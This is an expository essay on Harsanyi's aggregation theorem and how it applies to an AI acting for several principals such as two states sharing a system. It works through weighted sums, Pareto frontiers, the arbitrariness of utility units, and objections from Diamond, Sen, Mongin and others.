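# Harsanyi's Theorem and the Open Weights in an AI That Serves Several Principals

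## The problem of one AI with several principals

One AI system can act for more than one party. For instance, two states might build and own a powerful AI together instead of each building its own. Where the two wanted different things, the AI would have to compromise, so the states would have to agree beforehand how much it should favor each of them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, anyone choosing on behalf of a group should maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities, where a utility is a number that represents how much a member prefers an outcome. The theorem leaves the weights open. They may matter little to a couple who share a household robot, but they could be the most important part of a treaty between two rival powers that share an AI more capable than either.

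Joint ownership by states is so far only a proposal. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organization Forethought, outlines one version, a US-led project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the consortium through which states began to own communications satellites jointly in the 1960s. Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52 percent for the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves voting shares to future work. Vote shares differ from weights in Harsanyi's sense. Under simple majority rule, 52 percent of the votes decides everything, while a weight of 0.52 would have the AI favor one owner only slightly over a partner with the other 0.48.

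Governments have not gone nearly that far. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a communication channel for incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

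### Principals, policies and priors

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). A *principal* is a person, company or state on whose behalf the AI acts. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the AI does after every possible history of observations and actions. For example, the two states' policy would specify what the AI does if a satellite spots troops near a border on day 40, after the AI has already warned one side about something else. Nobody could write out such a rule in full. It is a mathematical stand-in for everything the principals might agree on at the start.

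A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a principal assigns before the AI observes anything. One state might put the chance of a bad harvest at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. Each principal uses its own prior to judge a policy. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability it gives that outcome under the policy, and the sum of these products is its *expected utility* from the policy. Principals who hold the same prior have a *common prior*. Fixed weights serve principals badly when their priors differ, but the basic problem is easier to see with a common prior.

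A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. If the shared AI left idle a data center that one state could use without harming the other, its policy would not be Pareto-optimal. Both states have reason to want to avoid such waste, whatever else they disagree about, but a Pareto-optimal policy can still be unfair.

### How gambles yield utilities

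A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one principal's preferences, including preferences over gambles. The gambles are needed because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveler who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure the gaps, we can offer the traveler a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveler is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4, because the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

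The procedure works only for preferences of a certain regularity. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions:

- Completeness: the traveler can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: for any middling option, some lottery between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
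- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same odds, into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a principal's choices fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when the preferences behind them meet all four.

Real people often break the last condition. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people then choose a 33 percent chance of $2,500 over a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. The theory therefore assumes that a principal has more consistent preferences than most people do, and presumably much more consistent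 preferences than a state, whose ministries may not agree on a ranking at all.

Even for a principal with perfectly consistent preferences, the numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok is at 4, still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If u is the old utility, the new one is 4u + 1. More generally, a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b. Changing b moves the zero point and changing a changes the size of the unit, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperatures.

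No instrument measures two people's utilities on a common scale, as a thermometer does for the temperatures of two rooms. Suppose a second traveler makes all the same choices as the first, down to the 3/4. One might be delighted with Cardiff while the other considers it only the best of several bad options, and their preferences over gambles would not reveal the difference. Adding their utilities together therefore requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare.

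### Alice, Bob and the quarter circle

Let the AI have two principals, Alice and Bob. Every policy gives Alice some expected utility x and Bob some expected utility y. Suppose that the available policies let them reach any pair (x, y), with neither number below zero, for which

x² + y² ≤ 1.

On a graph, these pairs fill a quarter circle with its corner at the origin. Zero is the least either principal can get from any policy, and 1 is what each would get from an AI that served only that principal. Using these numbers already involves choosing a zero and a unit for each principal.

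The curved edge is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of utility pairs that Pareto-optimal policies reach. At any pair inside the curve, the AI could do better for both Alice and Bob, for example by moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6). Along the curve, Alice can gain only if Bob loses.

A *weight* is the number by which the AI multiplies a principal's utility before adding. Give Alice the weight w₁ and Bob the weight w₂, neither of them negative and the two summing to 1. The AI then looks for the pair that maximizes

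w₁x + w₂y.

All pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and that line runs at right angles to an arrow drawn from the origin to the point (w₁, w₂). Slide the line outward along the arrow and the sum grows. Just before the line leaves the quarter circle it touches the edge at a single point. There it is a tangent, and a tangent to a circle meets the radius at right angles. The radius to that point must therefore run in the same direction as the arrow, which gives

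(x, y) = (w₁, w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²).

With equal weights, Alice and Bob each get 1/√2, or about 0.71. Other weights move the AI along the curve:

| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row is Pareto-optimal, including the last. Raising Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 increases her utility by 0.24 and reduces Bob's by 0.39. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases hers by less than 0.01 and reduces Bob's from 0.11 to 0.

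The arbitrary choice of unit affects which policy the AI chooses. Suppose Bob doubles all his reported utilities, so that y becomes 2y. His preferences have not changed, but an AI that gives equal weight to the reported numbers now maximizes x + 2y and chooses the policy at (0.45, 0.89) on the original scale. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has fixed both units. The choice of zero point does not matter, at least for a weighted sum. If Bob adds 10 to all his numbers, the total for every policy rises by the same amount, so the AI's choice does not change.

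The link between weights and the frontier holds well beyond circles. Critch and Russell assume that the AI can pick at random between two policies at the outset and then stick with the one it picked. Randomizing in this way can produce any pair on the straight line between two reachable pairs, so the region of reachable pairs has no dents. For each point on the frontier of such a region, there are weights that make the point a maximum of the weighted sum. The converse holds too, as long as both weights are above zero. (An AI that gives Bob a weight of exactly zero might break a tie between two policies that Alice likes equally by choosing the one that is worse for Bob.)

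The circle matches each pair of weights with its own point, but other shapes do not. Critch and Russell describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the two agree about all the facts, the frontier has a corner at (20, 20), and any weight for Alice between 1/3 and 2/3 leads the robot to cut the cake in half, so haggling over 0.4 or 0.6 would be pointless. At exactly 2/3, halving the cake ties with giving Alice all of it and with every lottery between the two, so the weights don't determine the outcome. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) suggests slightly adjusting the principals' utilities to bend straight edges of the frontier, like the one joining these two outcomes, into curves, so that the parties could aim at a specific point.

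### Form and numbers

How much the AI should favor each principal depends on two questions. The first is what form the AI's objective should take, namely whether it should be a weighted sum and whether the weights should stay fixed as the AI learns. The second is what the weights should be and what units they apply to, since the weights have no meaning without units.

For AI, the second part came up long before anyone treated it mathematically. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine might be able to impose its top goal on the world. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wanted that goal to be friendliness, but left open how "the amity should be apportioned" among people and other creatures. Bostrom wanted to avoid a machine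 that served only its creators or whoever had commissioned it. Beyond that, Bostrom thought the exact shares might not matter much, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

This is a serious reason to worry less about the weights, but only for goods that a larger economy can supply to everyone. Abundance doesn't help two states that each want to govern the same island. In conflicts like that, the weights may determine who prevails.

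Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, distinguished questions of "efficiency", which concern the size of the pie, from questions of "allocation", which concern its division. On the quarter circle, efficiency means reaching the curve and allocation means choosing a point on it. One threat to efficiency they listed was a race in which developers neglect safety in order to be first.

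The fear of such a race also lies behind the mathematical work on shared agents, which began in 2017. Critch started from the two nations and from a couple who buy a domestic robot, and argued that joint ownership must first attract both sides. Otherwise each side will get its own machine, and there will be no shared one whose values need to be settled. The couple could end up with robots in conflict with each other, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves less time to make either system safe. Later that year, Critch and Russell added the cases of office software that a team controls jointly and a security system that several companies or nations share. They took their opening question, whose values a powerful machine should serve, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential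 Decision-Making*, then built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment.

These papers are much more informative about the form of the objective than about the weights. Critch acknowledged this, noting that a policy of maximizing the first player's utility and ignoring the second player is Pareto-optimal, though no one would expect two nations to agree to it.

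## Harsanyi's theorem and why it yields a weighted sum

The quarter-circle example assumed that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. The AI could instead have aimed for equal utilities, or for the best result for whoever does worse. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) argues for the sum without assuming that utilities should be added. The argument requires that a group's preferences over gambles be as consistent as a rational individual's, and that the group share any preference its members all hold.

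### What the theorem assumes

Take a fixed set of people, a fixed set of outcomes and all the lotteries over those outcomes. A lottery includes the probability of each outcome in its description, so everyone who compares two lotteries uses the same probabilities. In the version that Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over the lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
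- The group's preferences over the same lotteries meet them too.
- The group's preferences satisfy a Pareto condition, which ties them to the members' preferences.

The "group" can be a society, a committee or an AI that acts for its members. Let U₁ to Uₙ be utility functions for the n members and W one for the group, and write U(p) for the expected utility of a lottery p. Then there are constants a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

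W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant b does not affect any choice. The a's are the weights. They are the same for every lottery, but the theorem does not determine their values.

It does restrict their signs, depending on which Pareto condition the group satisfies. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, distinguishes three:

| Condition | What it requires of the group | Weights |
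|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Indifference between p and q if every member is indifferent | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Ranking p at least as high as q if every member does | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and a strict preference for p if at least one member also strictly prefers it | Positive |

Pareto indifference is very weak by itself. Suppose two states face three outcomes: the first state gets a disputed island, the second gets it, or they fight. Each state's utility is 1 if it gets the island, 0 if its rival does and 0.3 if they fight. An AI that assigns utility 1 to war and 0 to both peaceful outcomes satisfies Pareto indifference, because its utility function is 2.5 − 2.5U₁ − 2.5U₂. Strong Pareto rules this AI out, because the AI prefers war to a fair lottery for the island, while both states prefer the lottery, which gives each an expected utility of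 0.5.

### A proof with fruit

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people using an example about fruit. Suppose an AI gives one piece each to Alice and Bob, who care only about their own fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Let a be Alice's utility for an apple and s be Bob's for a strawberry.

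The AI has its own utility scale, which we set to 0 at the outcome where Alice and Bob each get a coconut. Let w be the AI's utility when Alice gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its utility when Alice gets a coconut and Bob a banana. We want to find x, its utility when Alice gets an apple and Bob a strawberry.

1. To Alice, an apple is exactly as good as a lottery with probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference, so is the AI. The lottery is worth a·w + (1 − a)·0 to the AI, so an apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob must be worth aw.
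2. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Alice and a strawberry for Bob are worth sv.
3. Now consider two coin flips. In the *joint flip*, heads brings the apple and the strawberry, and tails brings two coconuts. In the *split flip*, heads brings Alice her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails brings Bob his strawberry and Alice a coconut. Either way, Alice has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the flips, so the AI is as well.
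4. The joint flip is worth x/2 to the AI, and the split flip is worth (aw + sv)/2. Therefore x = wa + vs.

This is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with w and v as the weights. Strong Pareto makes w positive, because giving Alice a banana and Bob a coconut is better for Alice than giving them a coconut each, and no worse for Bob. The same goes for v.

Step 3 is the main step in the argument. The joint flip leaves Alice and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, while the split flip always leaves one of them with a coconut. An AI that disliked unequal outcomes would prefer the joint flip. But Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two flips, so Pareto indifference requires the AI to be indifferent too. The AI therefore cannot care whether Alice's luck goes together with Bob's, which is why their utilities add.

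### The general proof and the gap in the original

In *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) gives a short proof for any finite number of people and outcomes. The proof treats a utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. Suppose there are four outcomes: both Alice and Bob get the fruit they want, neither does, only Alice does, or only Bob does. If getting the wanted fruit scores 1 and not getting it scores 0, Alice's list is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Bob's is (1, 0, 0, 1). A weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant is a linear combination of these two lists and the list (1, 1, 1, 1).

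Now take an AI that marks down the unequal outcomes and has the list (1, 0, 0.3, 0.3). No combination of the other three lists produces this one. If we picture each list as an arrow in four-dimensional space, the AI's arrow lies outside the flat space that the other three span. Its component at right angles to all three points in the direction (1, 1, −1, −1).

The entries of that direction sum to zero, so moving a lottery along it shifts probability between outcomes while the total stays at 1. The direction is at right angles to Alice's and Bob's lists, so the shift leaves their expected utilities unchanged. For example, if each outcome starts with a probability of 1/4 and all the probability moves onto the first two, Alice and Bob stay at 0.5, but the AI goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The AI then strictly prefers the new lottery while Alice and Bob are indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference.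 The same violation occurs whenever the group's list is not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant, so a group that satisfies Pareto indifference must have a list of that form. Hänni uses a separate geometric argument to show that, under semistrong Pareto, the weights can all be zero or positive.

The proof also shows when Pareto indifference places no limit on the AI's utility function. As Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, if the members' preferences are diverse enough, every possible list is a combination of their lists and the constant. This was true in the island example because there were only three outcomes, so even the utility function of the AI that loves war is a combination of the two states' utilities and a constant.

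Harsanyi's original proof relied on an unstated assumption that any result for one person can occur together with any result for another, as in the fruit example. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Resnik with noticing this in 1983, and report that Harsanyi stated the assumption only in 1992. It fails when two states want the same island, since no outcome gives the whole island to both. But the theorem holds without the assumption. Fishburn, Border and Selinger had each proved this by 1986, and Hänni's proof doesn't use the assumption either.

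### Single choices from a convex set

Harsanyi's theorem is easy to confuse with a related result from geometry, the rule already used for the quarter circle. In a convex region of utility pairs (one without dents), each Pareto-optimal pair maximizes some weighted sum. Let P be such a pair. The pairs better than P for both Alice and Bob fill the quadrant above and to the right of P, and none of them is in the region. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and here the line must pass through P. It cannot slope upward, or it would cut into the quadrant. An arrow at right angles to the line, pointing toward the quadrant, therefore has no negative coordinate. The arrow's coordinates are the weights, and no pair in the region has a higher weighted sum than P.

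The geometric result concerns one choice from one set of options, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns a whole preference ordering, with the same weights for every set of options. An AI that always picks the best pair with equal utilities would pick (0.71, 0.71) on the quarter circle, as equal weights recommend. If a new technology then doubled what the AI can do for Alice, the region would become x²/4 + y² ≤ 1. The AI would now pick (0.89, 0.89), which maximizes a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8. No single pair of weights fits both choices, so by Harsanyi's theorem they cannot come from one expected-utility ordering that satisfies strong Pareto.

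Principals who choose a single policy for as long as the AI operates can rely on the geometric result alone. They need only agree to avoid waste and allow lotteries between policies, without also agreeing that the AI should rank every possible lottery consistently.

A zero weight makes the line through P vertical or horizontal, which can cause a tie. Suppose Alice's and Bob's goals don't conflict, so that the region is a square with its top right corner at (1, 1). With a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, every pair on the right edge, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), gives the same weighted sum. An AI with these weights might well choose (1, 0). No pair is better for both of them, but (1, 1) is better for Bob and no worse for Alice, so (1, 0) is only *weakly Pareto-optimal*.

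Banning zero weights would rule out some fully Pareto-optimal options. On the quarter circle, (1, 0) is fully Pareto-optimal, but no pair of positive weights selects it. A tie-breaking rule handles both cases. Among the options that are best for Alice, the AI takes the one that is best for Bob.

### Mennen's argument for an AI that serves everyone

Alex Mennen applied the theorem to an AI meant to serve all of humanity in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Many people dislike adding up utilities, often because someone with enormous utilities could dominate the total. Mennen warned that any alternative can lead the AI to choose something worse for everyone.

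The argument replaces Pareto indifference with a premise that is harder to reject, namely that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does. Mennen also assumes that there is some option C that everyone prefers to another option D. If everyone is indifferent between A and B but the AI prefers B, then adding a small chance of C to A and an equal chance of D to B makes everyone prefer the mixture with A, so the AI must prefer it too. But if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the mixture with B, which is a contradiction. The AI must therefore be indifferent whenever everyone is, and Harsanyi's theorem applies.

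An example from Mongin and Pivato shows how an AI can go against everyone. A fair coin will decide how well Alice and Bob do under each of two plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Alice 9, Bob 81 | Alice 81, Bob 9 | 45 |
| Narrow gap | Alice 25, Bob 64 | Alice 64, Bob 25 | 44.5 |

Both prefer the plan with the wide gap. Suppose the AI adds the square roots of their utilities, which favors whoever is worse off. Whichever way the coin lands, the wide gap then scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the narrow gap scores 5 + 8 = 13, so the AI chooses the narrow gap against the wishes of both.

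Mennen argues against egalitarians that equality matters only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already include this aversion, so an extra bonus for equality would count the aversion twice. The example makes this argument less decisive. Alice and Bob each give up about 1 percent of their expected utility, and in return the unlucky one ends up with 25 instead of 9. Someone who cares about how people end up might accept that trade. It would still be odd for an AI that works for Alice and Bob to impose it when neither wants it.

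### Must the AI maximize expected utility?

Real principals will not satisfy the premises exactly. Their choices are often inconsistent, as in Allais's puzzle, and the theorem fails more seriously when their priors differ. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

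In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that the group's own preferences must fit expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, since the total is 1 either way. The independence condition then makes the AI indifferent between either of these and a coin flip. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both of them a fair chance.

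Many people share that intuition. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

An AI with equal weights may flip a coin to break a tie, but it has no reason to prefer the flip to choosing either person outright. If the good were worth 1.01 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the AI would give it to Alice. A comment on Mennen's post describes a harsher case. One agent wants at least 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants the same share turned into staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning if they fight. An AI with even slightly unequal weights would give one of them certain victory, so the other would do better to fight. Both would prefer a 50–50 lottery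 to war, but no expected-utility AI can strictly prefer that lottery to both of its possible results.

In 1975, Harsanyi replied to Diamond, arguing in part that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Amartya Sen objected that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. A weaker principle that Mongin and Pivato discuss, *statewise dominance*, supports Harsanyi's position better. Most theories of rational choice accept it, even if they reject expected utility. In one form, it requires indifference between two gambles whose results are equally good however the coin lands. If the AI considers giving the good to Alice and giving it to Bob equally valuable, then the result of the coin flip is as valuable as giving it to Alice, whether the coin lands heads or tails. To prefer the flip, the AI would have to reject statewise dominance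 too.

Harsanyi also argued that nature has already held a lottery, in which accidents of birth and life history decided who would be Alice and who would be Bob. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that nobody should reshuffle people's genes at random, because nature's draw has already taken place. But they think a new lottery is called for only when the competing claims are still balanced, and nature's draw doesn't always upset that balance. Two states negotiating over one AI are also unlikely to be persuaded by Harsanyi's reply, because they have no reason to treat their existing advantages as the result of a fair draw.

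A more practical worry is that an AI that prefers fair lotteries might never stop flipping coins. If it prefers a coin flip to giving the good to Alice, then after Alice wins, it seems it should prefer to flip again. Epstein and Segal answer that the two claims are no longer equal after the first flip, because Bob has had a fair chance and lost.

They then develop an alternative to Harsanyi's theorem. Individuals still maximize expected utility and strong Pareto still holds, but when the group is indifferent between two options that its members disagree about, it strictly prefers a fair lottery between them to either one. If a symmetry condition also holds, the group must maximize a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. A simple example is the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, which also appears in bargaining theory. In Diamond's case, the coin flip scores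 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and giving the good to Alice scores 1 × 0 = 0.

This rule is not a weighted sum, yet in a single choice it never picks a lottery that is worse for both. Mennen's warning therefore assumes that the AI has expected-utility preferences. Without that assumption, trouble can still arise when the AI makes several choices in a row. In an example from Epstein and Segal, Alice and Bob share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Each gets a utility of 10 from health, 2 from one unit of money and 3 from two. The best plan under the multiplication rule is to flip a coin for the health and give each of them one unit of money, for an expected utility of 7 each.

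Suppose Alice wins the health. If the AI now applies the same rule afresh, ignoring the lottery, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the AI abandons the plan. If Bob had won, it would likewise give Alice all the money. Both are therefore worse off before the flip, because each can expect only 6.5 instead of 7.

Epstein and Segal's remedy has the AI take into account what Bob could have won. After Alice's win, it adds 12 times Alice's utility and 2 times Bob's to the product, where 12 is what Bob would have received had the coin landed the other way, and 2 is what Alice would have received. Keeping to the plan now scores 172 and giving Bob all the money scores 156, so the AI keeps its promise. The drawback is that the AI must remember every lottery it has held and let the results affect its later choices.

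## Why the theorem leaves the weights open

Harsanyi's theorem cannot fix the weights by itself, mainly because each weight multiplies a utility whose unit is arbitrary. Peitler and Schlag add conditions to the theorem to fix the weights.

### Changing the unit

Suppose the AI ranks lotteries by

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b,

where U₁ and U₂ are Alice's and Bob's utility functions. If we multiply Alice's function by a positive number c, which leaves her preferences unchanged, and divide her weight by c, we get

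W = (a₁/c)(cU₁) + a₂U₂ + b.

The c's cancel, so every lottery keeps its value and the AI behaves exactly as before. With c = 10, Alice's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 without any loss to her.

If we change the unit but leave the weights alone, the AI does behave differently, as it did when Bob doubled his numbers. A larger change nearly shuts one of them out. Take the quarter circle again and write Alice's utility in units ten times smaller, as if switching from centimeters to millimeters. Her numbers now run from 0 to 10, while Bob's still run from 0 to 1. An AI that gives equal weight to the new numbers maximizes 10x + y, where x and y are utilities on the old scales, and so it picks

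(x, y) = (10, 1) / √101 ≈ (0.995, 0.100).

Under the old units, equal weights gave each of them 0.71. Bob now gets about a seventh of that, although neither person's preferences have changed. Keeping the old policy would require weights of 1/11 for Alice and 10/11 for Bob.

More generally, maximizing kx + y leads to the point (k, 1)/√(k² + 1), where k can be any positive number. Every point on the curve except its two ends is therefore the "equal weights" policy for some choice of units, so a treaty that required equal weights without naming the units would rule out almost none of the curve.

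The exchange rate between specific benefits does not depend on units. In the fruit example, the AI assigned a value of w to Alice getting a banana instead of a coconut, and v to the same improvement for Bob. The ratio w/v is a fact about the AI's preferences. Any positive ratio satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, so the principals must get the ratio from somewhere else. The ratio also does not separate the size of a benefit from the importance of the person who receives it. If w is twice v, the AI may consider the banana twice as good for Alice as for Bob, or it may consider the two benefits equal and give Alice twice the weight.

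In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) attribute the open weights to the many yardsticks that could serve as a common unit of utility. For lotteries, one kind of yardstick is a shift in probability that every member of the group welcomes. We scale each member's utility so that the shift is worth the same to everyone, then add the utilities.

The weights depend on the choice of yardstick, as the example of two states that want the same island and each value war at 0.3 shows. Suppose the yardstick shifts probability away from war and divides it evenly between the two peaceful outcomes. Each state then gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per unit of probability shifted, so they count equally. If 60 percent of that probability instead goes to the first state getting the island and 40 percent to the second getting it, the first state gains 0.3 and the second 0.1. The second state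 then needs three times the weight of the first to make their gains equal. Both states welcome both shifts, so Caradonna and Raines's test allows either one. If two principals' interests were directly opposed, no shift would please both, and they would have no common unit of this kind.

### Principals whose interests overlap

Even after everyone has agreed on units, more than one set of weights may describe the same AI. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the condition for uniqueness: no member's utility function may be a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. An example of theirs shows what happens otherwise. Add a third principal, Carol, whose utility is always twice Alice's plus twice Bob's, and let the AI maximize that same quantity. All of these weights then describe it correctly:

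| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

Nobody could tell from the AI's choices whether it serves only Carol or ignores her. The AI satisfies strong Pareto, but only some of the sets of weights that fit its choices are all positive. Utility functions must overlap in this way when there are few outcomes. With four outcomes, at most three utility functions can be independent in the required sense, so four principals never have unique weights.

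The AI does the same thing now whichever of these weights we write down, but the choice can matter if preferences change. Suppose two allied states have identical preferences and a combined weight of 0.6. While their preferences match, the AI acts the same way whether the treaty gives each state 0.3 or gives one state the full 0.6. But if an election changes the other state's aims, the second treaty gives those new aims no weight.

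### When preferences change

Harsanyi's theorem deals with a single *profile*, one list of everybody's preferences. If Bob's preferences change, the theorem applies again to the new list, but no premise connects the new weights with the old ones. An AI could use weights of 0.5 and 0.5, switch to 0.9 and 0.1 when Bob stops liking strawberries, and satisfy the theorem's premises both before and after the change.

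Amartya Sen objected to this in 1986, and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agrees with him that an argument for utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to. Otherwise it cannot express equal standing, which requires the AI's ranking to stay the same if Alice and Bob swap preferences. This requirement compares two preference profiles, but the theorem involves only one.

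Mongin rejects two ways of arguing for equal weights. The first requires the formula for W to treat Alice's and Bob's utilities symmetrically, but the theorem derives the formula from a particular profile, so any symmetry would be a coincidence. The second rescales the utilities until all the weights equal 1. This can be done with any positive weights, however lopsided the AI's exchange rate, and none of the theorem's axioms justifies it.

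Mongin's own solution uses a rule that assigns a group ranking to every possible profile of utility functions. The rule must satisfy Pareto indifference, expected utility, and an independence condition, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the utility numbers that people assign to those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights then apply to every profile. The weights are equal if the ranking also doesn't depend on which person has which utility function.

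This solves the problem of changing preferences but not the problem of units, because the rule takes utility numbers as its input, and someone must already have chosen their scales. Mongin also proves that the rule cannot ignore the scales. Suppose Alice has a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, and the AI compares two policies that give them utilities of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first scores 0.72 and the second 0.68. If we write Bob's numbers ten times larger, the scores become 2.88 and 3.56, and the AI prefers the second policy. A rule that ignores units must give the same answer both times. The only rules of this kind that can do so are dictatorial, meaning that they follow one principal and use the others' preferences, at most, to break ties.

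A treaty for a long-lived AI would therefore need a way to scale preferences that nobody holds yet. If the treaty let each new government pick its own scale, a state could gain influence just by reporting larger numbers.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

So far the trouble has been comparing one person's scale with another's. Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a further doubt, about whether the utilities measure anything that utilitarians care about even within one person's life. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument. It goes as follows:

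1. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being, so it needs a scale that shows how much better one outcome is for someone than another.
2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only which lotteries a person prefers.
3. Many scales fit those preferences. Expected utility does, but so does its cube, since cubing preserves the order of the numbers.
4. Harsanyi's premises give no reason to think that equal steps in expected utility are equal steps in well-being.
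5. The theorem therefore shows that the group's ranking can be written as a weighted sum of certain numbers, and does not show that those numbers measure well-being.

Suppose a coconut gives Alice a well-being of 0, an apple 25 and a banana 100. She is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of her well-being, which is 0 for a coconut, 5 for an apple and 10 for a banana. She is then indifferent between an apple for certain and a coin flip between a banana and a coconut, although the apple gives her only a quarter of the banana's well-being. If Bob is equally cautious, an AI with equal weights that meets all of Harsanyi's premises adds up the square roots of their well-being. Unlike utilitarianism, it gives extra help to whoever is worse off. It does this without overriding their preferences about gambles, since the square roots come from their own choices.

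Harsanyi was not persuaded. He complained that Sen would use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them a measure of welfare, and he called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that a later reply by Broome and Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that both critics had missed, but he still found the reply inadequate on normative grounds.

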